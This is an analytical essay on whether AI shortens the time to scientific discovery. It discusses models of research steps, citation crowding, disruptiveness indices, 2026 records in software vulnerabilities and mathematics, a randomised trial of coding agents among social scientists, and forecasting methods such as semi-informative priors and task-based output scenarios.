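Distant answers are also harder to find, since the researcher has less idea where to look. Researchers therefore choose a step between 2q and 3q and accept some risk of failure. Carnehl and Schneider prove that in this model, when research becomes easier, researchers take longer steps and succeed more often.

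The same model gives a reason to fund *moonshots*, discoveries far beyond the step that looks best in the short run. A jump of 6q is worth only about 1.15q at first. But the next researcher can work in the gap it leaves, guided by known answers on both sides, and a discovery in the middle of that gap brings the total value to 3q. Two ordinary steps would be worth slightly less, and the second would be more likely to fail.

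Moonshots are worthwhile only if the funder is patient and research costs are neither too low nor too high. When research costs nothing, researchers already take steps of 3q without failing, so a moonshot brings no improvement. In *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge*, Gans (2026) also finds that a moonshot is never the best plan in a two-period version of the model without costs. The original model may also exaggerate the benefit of moonshots, because it assumes that after one failure all later researchers repeat the same search and fail too.

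AI complicates the result that easier research makes people bolder. *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) adds an AI tool that perfectly answers any question between two known answers, if those answers are no further apart than the tool's reach. For example, given a drug's effects at 10 and 50 milligrams, the tool might predict its effects at 30, but not at 100. A discovery within reach of existing knowledge is then worth d instead of d − d²/(6q), because the tool removes the uncertainty from guesses in the gap.

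Scientists now have a reason to match their step to the tool. If research is nearly free and q is 1, a scientist working without the tool takes a step of 3, worth 1.5. A tool with a reach of 1 offers at most 1, so the scientist ignores it. One with a reach of 2 offers 2, so the scientist shortens the step to 2. Only a reach of more than 3 leads to longer steps than before. Suppose that a breakthrough lies 12 units beyond current knowledge:

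| Reach of the AI tool | Step the scientist chooses | Discoveries needed to get there |
|---|---|---|
| No tool, or less than 1.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |

A moderately capable tool can thus delay the breakthrough, but it at most doubles the number of discoveries needed, which happens when its reach is just above 1.5. If the tool also makes each discovery more than twice as fast, the breakthrough still comes sooner.

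Gans regards the shorter steps as a gain in efficiency, because each discovery is more useful immediately. But he also finds that a planner who cared about later discoveries would keep taking longer steps until the tool's reach was greater, so scientists adapt too soon to tools whose reach falls in a certain range. He adds that steps become shorter only if research is cheap enough, but his model seems to imply that this can happen at any research cost. A tool whose reach exactly matches the scientist's usual step makes that step more valuable at no extra cost, so a tool with a slightly shorter reach must also be worth adapting to.

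The argument depends on the assumption that AI only fills gaps between known answers. That was reasonable for many scientific tools in early 2025, but it poorly describes systems that can take research beyond what is known.

### Crowded fields

There is some evidence that AI users choose different problems. Hao, Xu, Li and Evans compared papers by natural scientists who used AI with papers by those who did not. The Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan summarise the 2024 version of the study in *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a letter to two US senators' offices. In that version, AI users published 67% more papers and received three times as many citations. They also moved towards problems with plenty of data and away from work that raised new questions or advanced theory. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 reports that AI users published about three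 times as many papers, while the range of topics shrank by about 5%.

Scientists who adopt AI early may have been more productive anyway, so AI may not have caused all of the difference in output. A 5% narrower range of topics is too small to cancel a large gain in speed, unless the missing topics were the most likely to lead to breakthroughs. The move away from new questions makes that possible, but nobody has shown it.

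Publishing more papers than researchers have time to read can slow the spread of new ideas. In 2021, before AI tools could write whole papers, Johan Chu and James Evans examined about 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field published more papers, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already famous, and new papers were less likely to become widely cited. They argued that researchers who face too many papers fall back on the ones everybody knows, so it is harder for new ideas to get attention.

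Suppose that 20 people in a field could build on an important new paper, and each reads 100 of the field's papers a year, chosen at random. If the field publishes 1,000 papers a year, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will read the important one. If it publishes 10,000, the chance falls to 18%.

Whether this delays progress depends on what the extra papers contain. If the number of important papers also rises tenfold, an average of 1.8 of them find a suitable reader each year instead of 0.88, so progress is faster despite the waste. If all 9,000 extra papers are routine, the one important paper is only about a fifth as likely to find a reader. Better search tools could help by showing people papers they would otherwise miss, but they could make matters worse if they rank papers by citation count.

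Some of the extra papers are also wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan collected reports of errors in the use of machine learning that affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. One common mistake is to include test data in the training data, which makes a model's predictions look better than they are. A false result can do more damage than an unread one, because other researchers may spend years building on it.

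### More papers without more progress

In *Could AI slow science?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) report that the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while the pace of progress, as far as anyone can measure it, stayed flat or fell. They call this the production-progress paradox. They argue that if the production of papers isn't the bottleneck, using AI to produce more of them makes as little sense as widening a road to relieve a traffic jam caused by a toll booth.

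Their evidence that progress has slowed comes from several kinds of data. Scientists who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, although far more people were doing research by then. In 1970, about 90% of the papers behind that year's Nobel Prizes were less than 20 years old, but by 2015 the figure was 50%. That could mean that great discoveries have become rarer, or that scientists wait longer for a prize because the number of good candidates has risen while the number of prizes has stayed the same.

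The most disputed evidence concerns *disruptiveness*. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) measured whether later authors who cite a paper also cite the older work that it built on. If they stop citing the older work, the paper has presumably replaced it. The index is

**disruptiveness = (A − B) / (A + B + C)**

where A is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and C is the number that cite only its references. With A at 60 and B and C at 20 each, the index is 0.4. Park and colleagues found that average scores fell steeply between 1945 and 2010, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant.

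Changes in how people cite could produce some of this decline. Suppose authors start writing longer reference lists, and 20 of the 60 papers in group A now cite an older source as well. A falls to 40, B rises to 40, and the index drops from 0.4 to zero, although nobody's opinion of the paper has changed.

Missing data can also raise a paper's score. If a database contains none of the paper's references, B and C are zero and the paper gets the highest possible score of 1. Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that such papers are more common in older records and account for much of the measured decline. Park and colleagues replied that the decline remains after they allow for this. The index also gives odd results for some individual papers. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that it does not count the AlphaFold paper as disruptive.

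Even if the decline is real, it doesn't show that producing papers faster slows progress. In Kortum's model, research effort has to keep growing just to sustain a steady flow of improvements, so we should expect a constant number of breakthroughs from ever more papers even if the papers do no harm. Kapoor and Narayanan are not convinced that the easy discoveries have run out, because new fields such as genetics and computer science keep providing more. That is a fair objection to the claim that science is nearly finished, but it doesn't show that overproduction caused the decline, and they accept that researchers are far from agreeing on a cause. They also accept that the fall in progress per unit of input is much clearer than any fall in progress overall.

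### Better predictions from a wrong theory

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that better tools can prolong the life of a mistaken theory. Their example is the old Earth-centred model of the universe. Astronomers made it predict the planets' positions accurately by adding *epicycles*, small circles that each planet follows while it travels around a larger one. Whenever a prediction failed, they could add another circle. The Sun-centred model was no more accurate at first. Kapoor and Narayanan say it won because it was simpler, so making predictions more accurate would never have led astronomers to it.

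AI could produce the modern equivalent of epicycles in many fields at once. A flexible model can fit the data so well that nobody feels the need for a better theory. Kapoor and Narayanan cite an experiment by Vafa and colleagues, who trained a neural network on ten million planetary orbits. It predicted orbits extremely well without learning the law of gravity.

The history of astronomy supports this argument less than it seems. Copernicus also used epicycles, so his model was not as simple as people often suppose. Better observations did much to overturn the old system. In 1610 Galileo's telescope showed that Venus goes through a full set of phases, which the traditional model could not produce. Kepler gave up circular orbits because his best one missed Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars by eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. Refusing to accept that small error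 helped him reach the right theory.

This suggests that the danger is greatest when researchers use flexible models and test them only on data like those they were trained on. Kepler noticed the error because a circle can't be adjusted to fit everything. A neural network trained on the same observations would probably have fit the eight-arcminute discrepancy, so nobody would have noticed the error. Tests under unfamiliar conditions would expose many such mistakes, and faster research makes those tests easier to run.

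Speed can also drive people out of a field. While he was still young, the mathematician William Thurston proved many of the main theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians then advised each other to stay away because he was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying the subject. Thurston thought that plenty of interesting problems remained, and that neighbouring areas would have advanced much faster if people had stayed. He blamed their departure partly on his own writing, which newcomers found hard to follow, and partly on a system that gives credit for theorems but little for helping others understand them. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that AI could have the same effect on a larger scale by solving open problems without anyone understanding the solutions.

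A commenter on a repost of the essay objected that it discusses AI similar to the language models of July 2025, while the predictions it opposes are about very different future systems. The objection is strongest against the argument about wrong theories, because an AI system that could propose and test new theories would not be limited to improving the predictions of old ones. It is weaker against the argument about crowding, because people will still have limited time to read what the systems produce, however good the systems become.

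## Has AI shortened the time to discovery so far?

Most figures about AI and science count attempts or publications, but AI can help researchers produce more of both without leading to any particular discovery sooner. A better guide is a record that began before AI could contribute, such as the number of flaws found in a program each year or the number of problems solved from an old list.

Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined such records in August 2026, according to the *Notes* of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. By then people were finding software vulnerabilities much faster than in 2025. Progress in mathematics had sped up somewhat, but public records for algorithmic efficiency showed no clear change.

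### Software vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw that could let an attacker misuse a program. It sits in the code until somebody finds it, and a working attack proves that it is real. Disclosures rose steeply in 2026:

| Software | Disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
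| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1% |

In this field, more output does mean earlier discoveries. If researchers used to find 3% of a program's remaining flaws each year and now find 24%, the average time to find a flaw falls from 33 years to about four.

The additional flaws may be less important, though. In cURL, a tool for transferring data, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI were low-severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Across all software, the number of published vulnerabilities was 45% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have used was 10% higher. Attacks often come months or years after disclosure, so the second figure could still rise.

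Some of the rise also comes from people searching more. In April 2026 Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use of one of its models to find and fix vulnerabilities. We don't know how many searches people ran, so we can't tell whether AI finds more flaws per attempt or just makes attempts cheap enough to run in huge numbers.

### Algorithms and low-hanging fruit

The public records on algorithms show no clear change of pace on any of the seven problems they cover, which include chess, text compression, matrix multiplication, and training small neural networks quickly. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and by August its developers had credited a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster. An AI system set a record for training an image classifier, cutting the time by 23%, but people had made improvements of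 that size before.

Some of these records could hardly have shown an acceleration. The figures for one commercial solver of planning problems come once a year and end in 2025, and nobody has set a new record in the compression contest since October 2023. Companies may also keep their best improvements secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports this explanation. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it put progress at Anthropic at roughly twice its earlier rate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

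Another possible explanation is that AI agents make only the easier improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the upper branches. People pick more slowly and can reach the whole tree. Suppose that people find the remaining improvements at a rate a, that AI adds a rate b for the share w within its reach, and that both work steadily. After time t,

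**share not yet found = w × e^(−(a + b)t) + (1 − w) × e^(−at)**

Take 100 possible improvements, of which AI can reach 40. If a is 0.05 a year and b is 2, the expected numbers found are:

| | People alone | People and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 4.9 | 37.8 |
| Year 2 | 4.6 | 7.3 |
| Year 3 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Total | 13.9 | 48.3 |

In the model, AI brings most of the 40 easier improvements forward by many years, but the other 60 arrive when they would have anyway. By the third year, fewer discoveries are made each year than would have been without AI, because AI has already made so many of the ones that people would have made. In practice, people would probably turn to the harder problems, which would bring those forward too. The model leaves this out because it assumes that people search the whole tree at random.

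The model predicts a jump with each new generation of AI because a better system can find better solutions. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents in March 2026 could improve a well-studied algorithm by as much as a professional could in one week to one month, but running the agent again would not produce the same gain.

The contest to train the NanoGPT language model as fast as possible fits this picture. By early 2026, 77 records had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4, an average of about 4.4% per record. Two of the improvements that AI contributed saved about 1% each, while Muon, a training method that people devised, saved 21%. In a separate experiment, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a similar program over two days. About 20 helped, and together they cut the training time by about 11%. Karpathy had not found them himself, but he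 did not consider them groundbreaking.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes the same pattern in more detail. An agent trying to improve a neural network's design made most of its progress with its first six hypotheses. The next seven brought small gains, and few of the following 29 helped. The agent kept proposing plausible variations without detecting that it had exhausted the possibilities open to it. Progress resumed only after a person widened the range of changes the agent could make.

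However, agents sometimes stall before they reach their limit. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), a single agent and a group of four working in parallel both stopped improving early. A team of four that shared its work also stalled, but it began to improve again each time the researchers erased its history and restarted it from the best solution so far. Its final results were up to 39% better than the single agent's and up to 15% better than the parallel group's. Some discoveries that seem out of reach may therefore only require restarting the search, as happened with the timetabling problems.

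The low-hanging fruit explanation is plausible for the NanoGPT contest, where people can compare individual contributions. It can explain why vulnerabilities are different only by assuming that more of them are easy to find. METR's researchers planned a follow-up comparing this explanation with others, but METR's *Notes* listed none by late November 2026.

### Mathematics since August

In August the case for an acceleration in mathematics was still fairly weak. AI had helped to settle the Jacobian conjecture, one of the 18 problems on Stephen Smale's 1998 list. It had also helped to settle one and a half of the 100 problems on a list by Ben Green. By early 2026 AI had helped with about fifty of the problems that Paul Erdős left behind, but Terence Tao described its contribution as "knocking off the easiest of the problems".

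Much larger results followed on 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 open problems, and the manuscripts report solutions or progress on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. Of the results, 42% come with formal proofs that the program Lean can check. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, and 14 others needed repairs.

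On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open for 167 years. Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The conjecture, open since the late 1970s, is that computing a quantity called the permanent of a matrix takes impractically many additions and multiplications.

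To judge whether these discoveries came early, we need to know how long such problems usually stay open. The research group AI Impacts estimated this from conjectures listed on Wikipedia, before AI could contribute much. An open conjecture had a roughly constant chance of being resolved each year, about 0.6%, so half were still open after about 117 years.

The seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, allow a simple test. At a rate of 0.6% per problem per year, we would expect people to have solved one by the middle of 2026, and they had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. Then two more, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, were solved within three months. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger one on the day of the Riemann announcement (Williams,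 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

At the old rate, the chance of solving two or more of the remaining six problems in a given three months is about one in 30,000. Two solutions in any other three months since 2000 would have been just as striking, but allowing for that raises the chance only to about one in 300, so luck is a poor explanation.

OpenAI's October results also look earlier than mathematicians would have reached them. At the rate of 0.6% a year for conjectures listed on Wikipedia, mathematicians would solve about 24 of 4,000 problems a year, so the roughly 234 that the model fully solved would take them about ten years. This comparison favors the model, because Wikipedia tends to list famous conjectures that have gone unsolved for a long time. Between 2019 and 2025, mathematicians solved just under two of the 100 problems on Green's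 list each year. At that rate, they would take about three years to solve 234 of 4,000 problems.

Either way, the gain is a jump and not yet a higher yearly rate. The same model would presumably solve far fewer problems if OpenAI ran it again on the remaining 3,600. But the several jumps during 2026 suggest that models can solve more of the problems as they improve.

### Checking, trying and choosing

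AI could have shortened these searches by making proofs easier to check, by making many more attempts, or by choosing better what to try.

Fast automated checking was essential to proving the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several checking programs accepted it. Alpöge also tried to produce a readable version. It passed 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at ten pages a day would take 68 years. Time to discovery includes the time people take to recognise a success, so without Lean the discovery might still have been decades away.

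The October results depended less on repeated attempts at each problem. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took computing worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost about the same, each full solution cost $1,700 to $17,000, counting those failures. That is far too little computing to find long proofs by trying every sequence of steps, so the model must have been choosing promising steps.

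The number of problems attempted did matter, because OpenAI could try all 4,000, fail on more than 90% of them and still get hundreds of results. A mathematician can seriously attempt only a limited number of hard problems in a career and has to guess which ones can be solved.

People still chose the problems, and for the Riemann hypothesis a person also influenced the approach. Alpöge describes guiding the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. We don't know how long Alpöge or Claude would have needed alone.

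There is less evidence that AI chooses good questions. The physicist Matthew Schwartz let Claude look for problems that suited it, and it found connections between his calculations and more than a dozen other fields, including ecology and population genetics. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) says the connections were often correct but scientifically unremarkable at first. He then worked with experts in those fields to steer the project towards questions they cared about.

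Some mathematicians object that a correct answer is only part of a discovery. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that the aim of mathematics is understanding, and that people who lack it can't work out what to ask next. On this view, the Riemann hypothesis is settled, but much of the discovery remains to be made because nobody has yet explained why the hypothesis is true. This matters less to someone who only needs the answer. Many earlier theorems assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and their conclusions now hold whether or not anyone understands the proof.

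One more searcher can add little to the speed of discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP almost simultaneously, so removing just one of them would hardly have delayed the result. The delay would have been somewhat longer if OpenAI hurried its release after seeing Anthropic's. AI as a whole may still have brought the result forward by decades.

### Fields where tests are slow

Nothing comparable has happened in fields that depend on experiments. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combined a survey of more than 600 scientists with records of 15 million conversations with Google's AI model Gemini. Scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of this time back into research.

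Someone who works 45 hours a week and saves seven of them can do about 1.18 times as much. But Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of scientists who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking what the AI produced. If this checking time has not already been subtracted from the seven hours, those scientists save about five hours or less.

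Hall also reports that 41% of the scientists had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Amdahl's law predicts this shift when only the early stages speed up. These are the scientists' own impressions, though, and the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may attract heavy AI users.

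A backlog can still help a little if scientists test their best ideas first. Suppose a laboratory thinks of 12 hypotheses a year, can test 10, and ranks them with a predictive validity of 0.4. If AI raises the number of hypotheses to 20, equally good on average, the average quality of those tested rises from about 0.12 to 0.32 standard deviations above the mean. The laboratory runs the same number of tests, but each is somewhat more likely to succeed. If it tests hypotheses in the order they arrive, the extra ones only add to the backlog.

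Robots could shorten the queue in some fields. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built automated virtual laboratories, told Hall that the experiments machines can run are still mostly in chemistry, and that animal work is much harder to automate. Existing automated laboratories can also be extremely expensive.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. More than half of the average scientist's research messages concerned reading and writing. The survey measures what enthusiastic users expect, and the speed-up scenarios in Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) are also projections, so neither is evidence that discoveries already come sooner.

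### A randomised trial

Surveys can't show what the same scientists would have done without AI. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial designed to find out. The researchers recruited social scientists who did not yet use coding agents (AI systems that write and run code). They gave 400 randomly chosen participants two months of free access to Claude Code and followed them for six months. A control group of 560 received no free access, according to *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026).

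| | Offered Claude Code | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI to clean data | 34% | 25% |
| Used AI for analysis | 42% | 35% |
| Used AI to check that results were robust | 39% | 28% |

The group with access started 14% more empirical projects. It submitted or posted an estimated 3.5% more papers, but the 95% confidence interval presumably behind Faisal's figures runs from 6.4% fewer to 14.5% more. The trial therefore found no clear increase in papers, but it doesn't rule out one as large as the increase in projects. An AI grader rated the two groups' papers about equally good.

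Six months is also a short time in social science, and many of the extra projects would still have been under way. Some of the control group used AI too, and by the end 14% were paying for the plan that includes Claude Code, compared with 31% of those who had received it free. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering access, which is probably smaller than the effect of using a coding agent rather than never using one.

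If the extra projects never become papers, the researchers may have been right to drop them. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (2026) models a researcher who looks for a project and then decides whether to develop or abandon it. When projects are quicker to find, the researcher becomes choosier because starting again takes less time. More projects could therefore lead to better papers without leading to many more papers. The trial has so far produced no evidence of better papers.

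### More papers

Paper counts have risen much faster elsewhere. Monthly submissions to arXiv, where many scientists post papers before publication, roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions in combinatorics, a branch of mathematics, rose from 377 in January to 743 in July.

On 1 October arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. It called the limit a stopgap in response to AI, and its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". *Times Higher Education* reported that submissions still rose to 42,152 in October. Most of the growth probably comes from people who submit one or two papers a month, whom the limit doesn't affect.

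The number of papers is a poor measure of discoveries even when the results are real. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, criticises OpenAI for spreading its 372 results over 719 manuscripts and for failing to credit earlier ideas properly. Counting those manuscripts would give almost twice as many advances as there were. The number of solutions to old problems also rose in 2026, most visibly for the Erdős problems, but the dates of the solutions are too uncertain to show whether it rose as fast as the number of papers.

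A large number of new results can also change what researchers are willing to share. Terence Tao said that OpenAI's math release disrupted some junior mathematicians' projects, and warned that people might stop sharing problems they hope to work on (EconoTimes, *Terence Tao Says OpenAI Math Release Disrupted Junior Researchers' Work*, 2026). Such secrecy would lead more researchers to duplicate each other's work and could slow the field, though nobody has measured this yet.

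### Successes without failures

People announce successes and seldom mention how many attempts failed. OpenAI's October release was unusually informative because it included the number of problems tried. The model made progress on about 9% of them, whereas OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, according to Leech and colleagues. The two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty, so the model did not necessarily get worse. But someone who saw only the successful proofs could not have known whether the success rate was 9% or 45%. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so it is hard to judge how much help the model had with the rest.

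Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can also mislead, because the users may already have been more productive. Alongside the trial, Anthropic followed about 250 social scientists who had already chosen to use coding agents. They had posted 27% more papers than the others, and their papers scored higher for quality. Among researchers given access at random, the estimated gain in papers was only 3.5%. The early users' greater experience with the tools may explain part of the difference, but many of them were probably more productive to begin with.

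Fixed lists of problems avoid some of this bias, because somebody chose the problems before anyone knew which ones AI could solve. One such list, the Open Problems Project, contains 78 problems in computational geometry. By August 2026 people had solved 17 of them, 13 by 2010 and four since. None of the solvers credited AI.

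## How do forecasts of faster science use these models?

Past records can show whether discoveries have come sooner, but not what would happen if research sped up much further. Forecasters mostly estimate that in one of two ways. Some count attempts and work out the chance that one of them succeeds. Others list the tasks that make up research, estimate how much of each task AI can do, and add up the results.

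### Counting attempts

AI Impacts could estimate that mathematicians resolve about 0.6% of open conjectures a year because mathematicians had already resolved many. There is no such rate for a single goal that nobody has reached. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, developed a method for this situation and applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do almost any intellectual task as well as people can. He treats the years of work as a series of trials that all have the same chance of success, as Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains. Nobody knows that chance, so the forecaster starts with a range of possible values and gives more weight to the lower ones after each failure.

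Suppose the forecaster would have given the very first trial a chance of 1/N, and holds this opinion as firmly as if it came from seeing one success and N − 1 failures. After n real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(N + n), and

**chance of success within the next m trials = m / (N + n + m − 1)**

Suppose researchers have pursued a goal for 70 years without success. If each year counts as one trial and the first trial had a 1/300 chance of success, the chance of success in the next 20 years is 20/389, or about 5%. If research speeds up so that each year counts as ten trials, the chance rises to 200/569, or about 35%.

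Ten times as many trials therefore make success only 6.8 times as likely. Part of the shortfall arises because no probability can exceed 100%. If the forecaster knew that every trial had a chance of exactly 1/370, the 20-year figure would rise from 5.3% to 42%, still less than tenfold. The rest of the shortfall, from 42% to 35%, arises because the forecaster doesn't know the chance. Among a thousand fields that had all failed for 70 years, those with a fairly good approach would soon succeed, so most of the extra trials would take place in fields where the approach hardly works, and would achieve little.

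Running trials ten times faster still cuts the median wait by a factor of ten. The forecaster gives even odds of success within 369 more trials, which would take 369 years at the old pace and about 37 at the new one.

The answer depends heavily on the first-trial chance:

| First-trial chance | Next 20 years, normal pace | Next 20 years, ten times the trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10.6% | 54% |
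| 1 in 300 | 5.1% | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 16% |

A commenter on the LessWrong version of Epoch AI's explanation, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, argued that the method is useless because a "first trial" isn't clearly defined and so can't have a sensible probability. That seems too harsh. Forecasters can't use the field's own record to choose between starting at 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, but the record does limit how optimistic they can be. Even someone who gave the first trial a 50% chance of success would, after 70 failures, see only a 22% chance of success within 20 years at the normal pace. This limit also depends on a judgement about how firmly to hold the initial estimate, since a forecaster who held it more firmly would revise it less after the failures.

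### What counts as a trial

If one trial is one calendar year, faster research doesn't change the forecast, because a year in which laboratories do ten times as much research still counts as one trial. Davidson therefore also considered trials based on researcher-years and on the computing power that developers use.

The choice can matter more than the speed-up. Suppose the number of researchers in a field has grown by 5% a year for 70 years and continues to grow at that rate. Three forecasters all start with a 19% chance that the field would succeed within those first 70 years, as in the example above, and differ only in what they count:

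| One trial is | Chance of success in the next 20 years |
|---|---|
| A calendar year | 5% |
| A researcher-year | 24% |
| A 1% increase in the total research done so far | 3% |

The next 20 years will contain 1.7 times as many researcher-years as the previous 70, so the second forecaster expects a lot of progress in them. The third forecaster counts 1% increases in the cumulative number of researcher-years. There have been about 640 of these since the end of the first year, and there will be only about 100 in the next 20 years.

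Researcher-years are a suitable unit for a search like compound screening, where the thousandth test is as likely to succeed as the first. Percentage increases suit plant breeding, because breeders can keep setting records only if the total number of varieties grows by a constant percentage. Forecasters who choose a unit are therefore assuming a model of research, and they should state which one.

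Davidson's central estimate was about an 8% chance that someone would develop AGI by 2036, and other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1% to 18%. He also considered versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements. The method leaves out most evidence about what AI systems can already do. Leaving it out made some sense as a starting point in 2021, but after the mathematical results of 2026, this evidence should count for far more than the number of years since AI research began. The method is more useful for goals where nobody can tell how close success is.

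### Adding up tasks

Forecasters who add up tasks usually estimate how much research people will do, and not whether it will succeed. The most detailed recent example is Anthropic's November 2026 study of how scientists use Claude, whose lead authors are Johannes Hermle, Benjamin Jones and Lukas Althoff. It contains three scenarios for research output on a fixed budget:

| Field | Today's AI, used by everyone | AI does 75% of non-physical work | AI does all non-physical work |
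|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times | About 7 times | 15–16 times |
| Computer science | 1.96 times | Almost 8 times | 15–16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 2–3 times | 3–4 times |

A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (박정환, 2026), stresses that the researchers present these as scenarios based on assumptions, not as forecasts. They started from a list of 7,262 research tasks, with estimates of the hours scientists spend on each. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), they then ranked the tasks by judging, for pairs of tasks, which one AI could do better, and used scientists' survey answers to convert the ranking into the share of human hours that AI could take over. Today's AI could take over 27% to 52% of the hours, depending on the field.

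The scenarios also need a price for the AI's work. 新智元 reports that an AI agent costs $30 an hour in the model and a researcher $95, and that the agent needs 0.2 hours to replace an hour of human work. Six dollars of AI therefore replaces $95 of labor. If AI takes over a share p of the hours, the same budget pays for more research by a factor of

**1 / ((1 − p) + p × 6/95)**

This is Amdahl's law applied to costs. It gives 1.95 for a share of 52% and 1.34 for a share of 27%, close to the study's highest and lowest results for today's AI (2.02 in statistics and 1.35 in art). For a share of 100% (p = 1), it gives 95/6, or about 16. This is the study's most striking number, but it is only the ratio of two assumed costs and would double if AI cost half as much.

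For laboratory fields, where physical work takes about 40% of the hours, the same formula gives only 2.3. The study's figure of three to four is closer to the result of Benjamin Jones's earlier model, in which laboratories can spend some of the money they save on the work that remains expensive. With his usual value of −1 for θ, the gain is

**1 / (0.4 + 0.6 × √(6/95))² ≈ 3.3**

Halving the cost of AI would raise this only to 3.9, and free AI would raise it to 6.25. Cheaper AI matters much less here than robots that could do the physical work.

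Art gains least from today's AI, because so much of the work is interpretation, which is hard to train AI systems to do. But it involves little physical work, so in the third scenario it gains about as much as computer science.

### Output is not speed

Research output can grow 16-fold without a given discovery arriving 16 times sooner. In Anthropic's scenarios, AI needs a fifth of the time a person would take, and each hour costs about a third as much. A project made up entirely of such work, done one step at a time, would finish five times as fast. The rest of the gain comes from running about three times as many projects in parallel. In a laboratory field where 40% of the time is physical work, a single project would finish only about 1.9 times as fast, even though the field's total output would more than triple.

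Another weakness is that the simulations don't fully count the cost of equipment and materials, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes. In Benjamin Jones's earlier example, machines, materials and buildings take a third of research spending. If that third became no cheaper and AI did everything else at 6/95 of the cost, his model would give a gain of about four, even with no physical work for people to do. Statisticians need little equipment, so these costs would probably reduce the gain less in their field.

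The task data are also rough. A language model sorted the study's 207,049 conversations by task. When the researchers tested it on artificial conversations with known labels, it chose the right task 69% of the time and was more accurate about broad fields. The study's estimates of AI's abilities also come from a language model's judgements. On the other hand, the hours leave out teaching, reviewing and similar duties, which take an estimated 63% of researchers' time, according to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*. The scenarios don't count the research AI could add by freeing some of that time.

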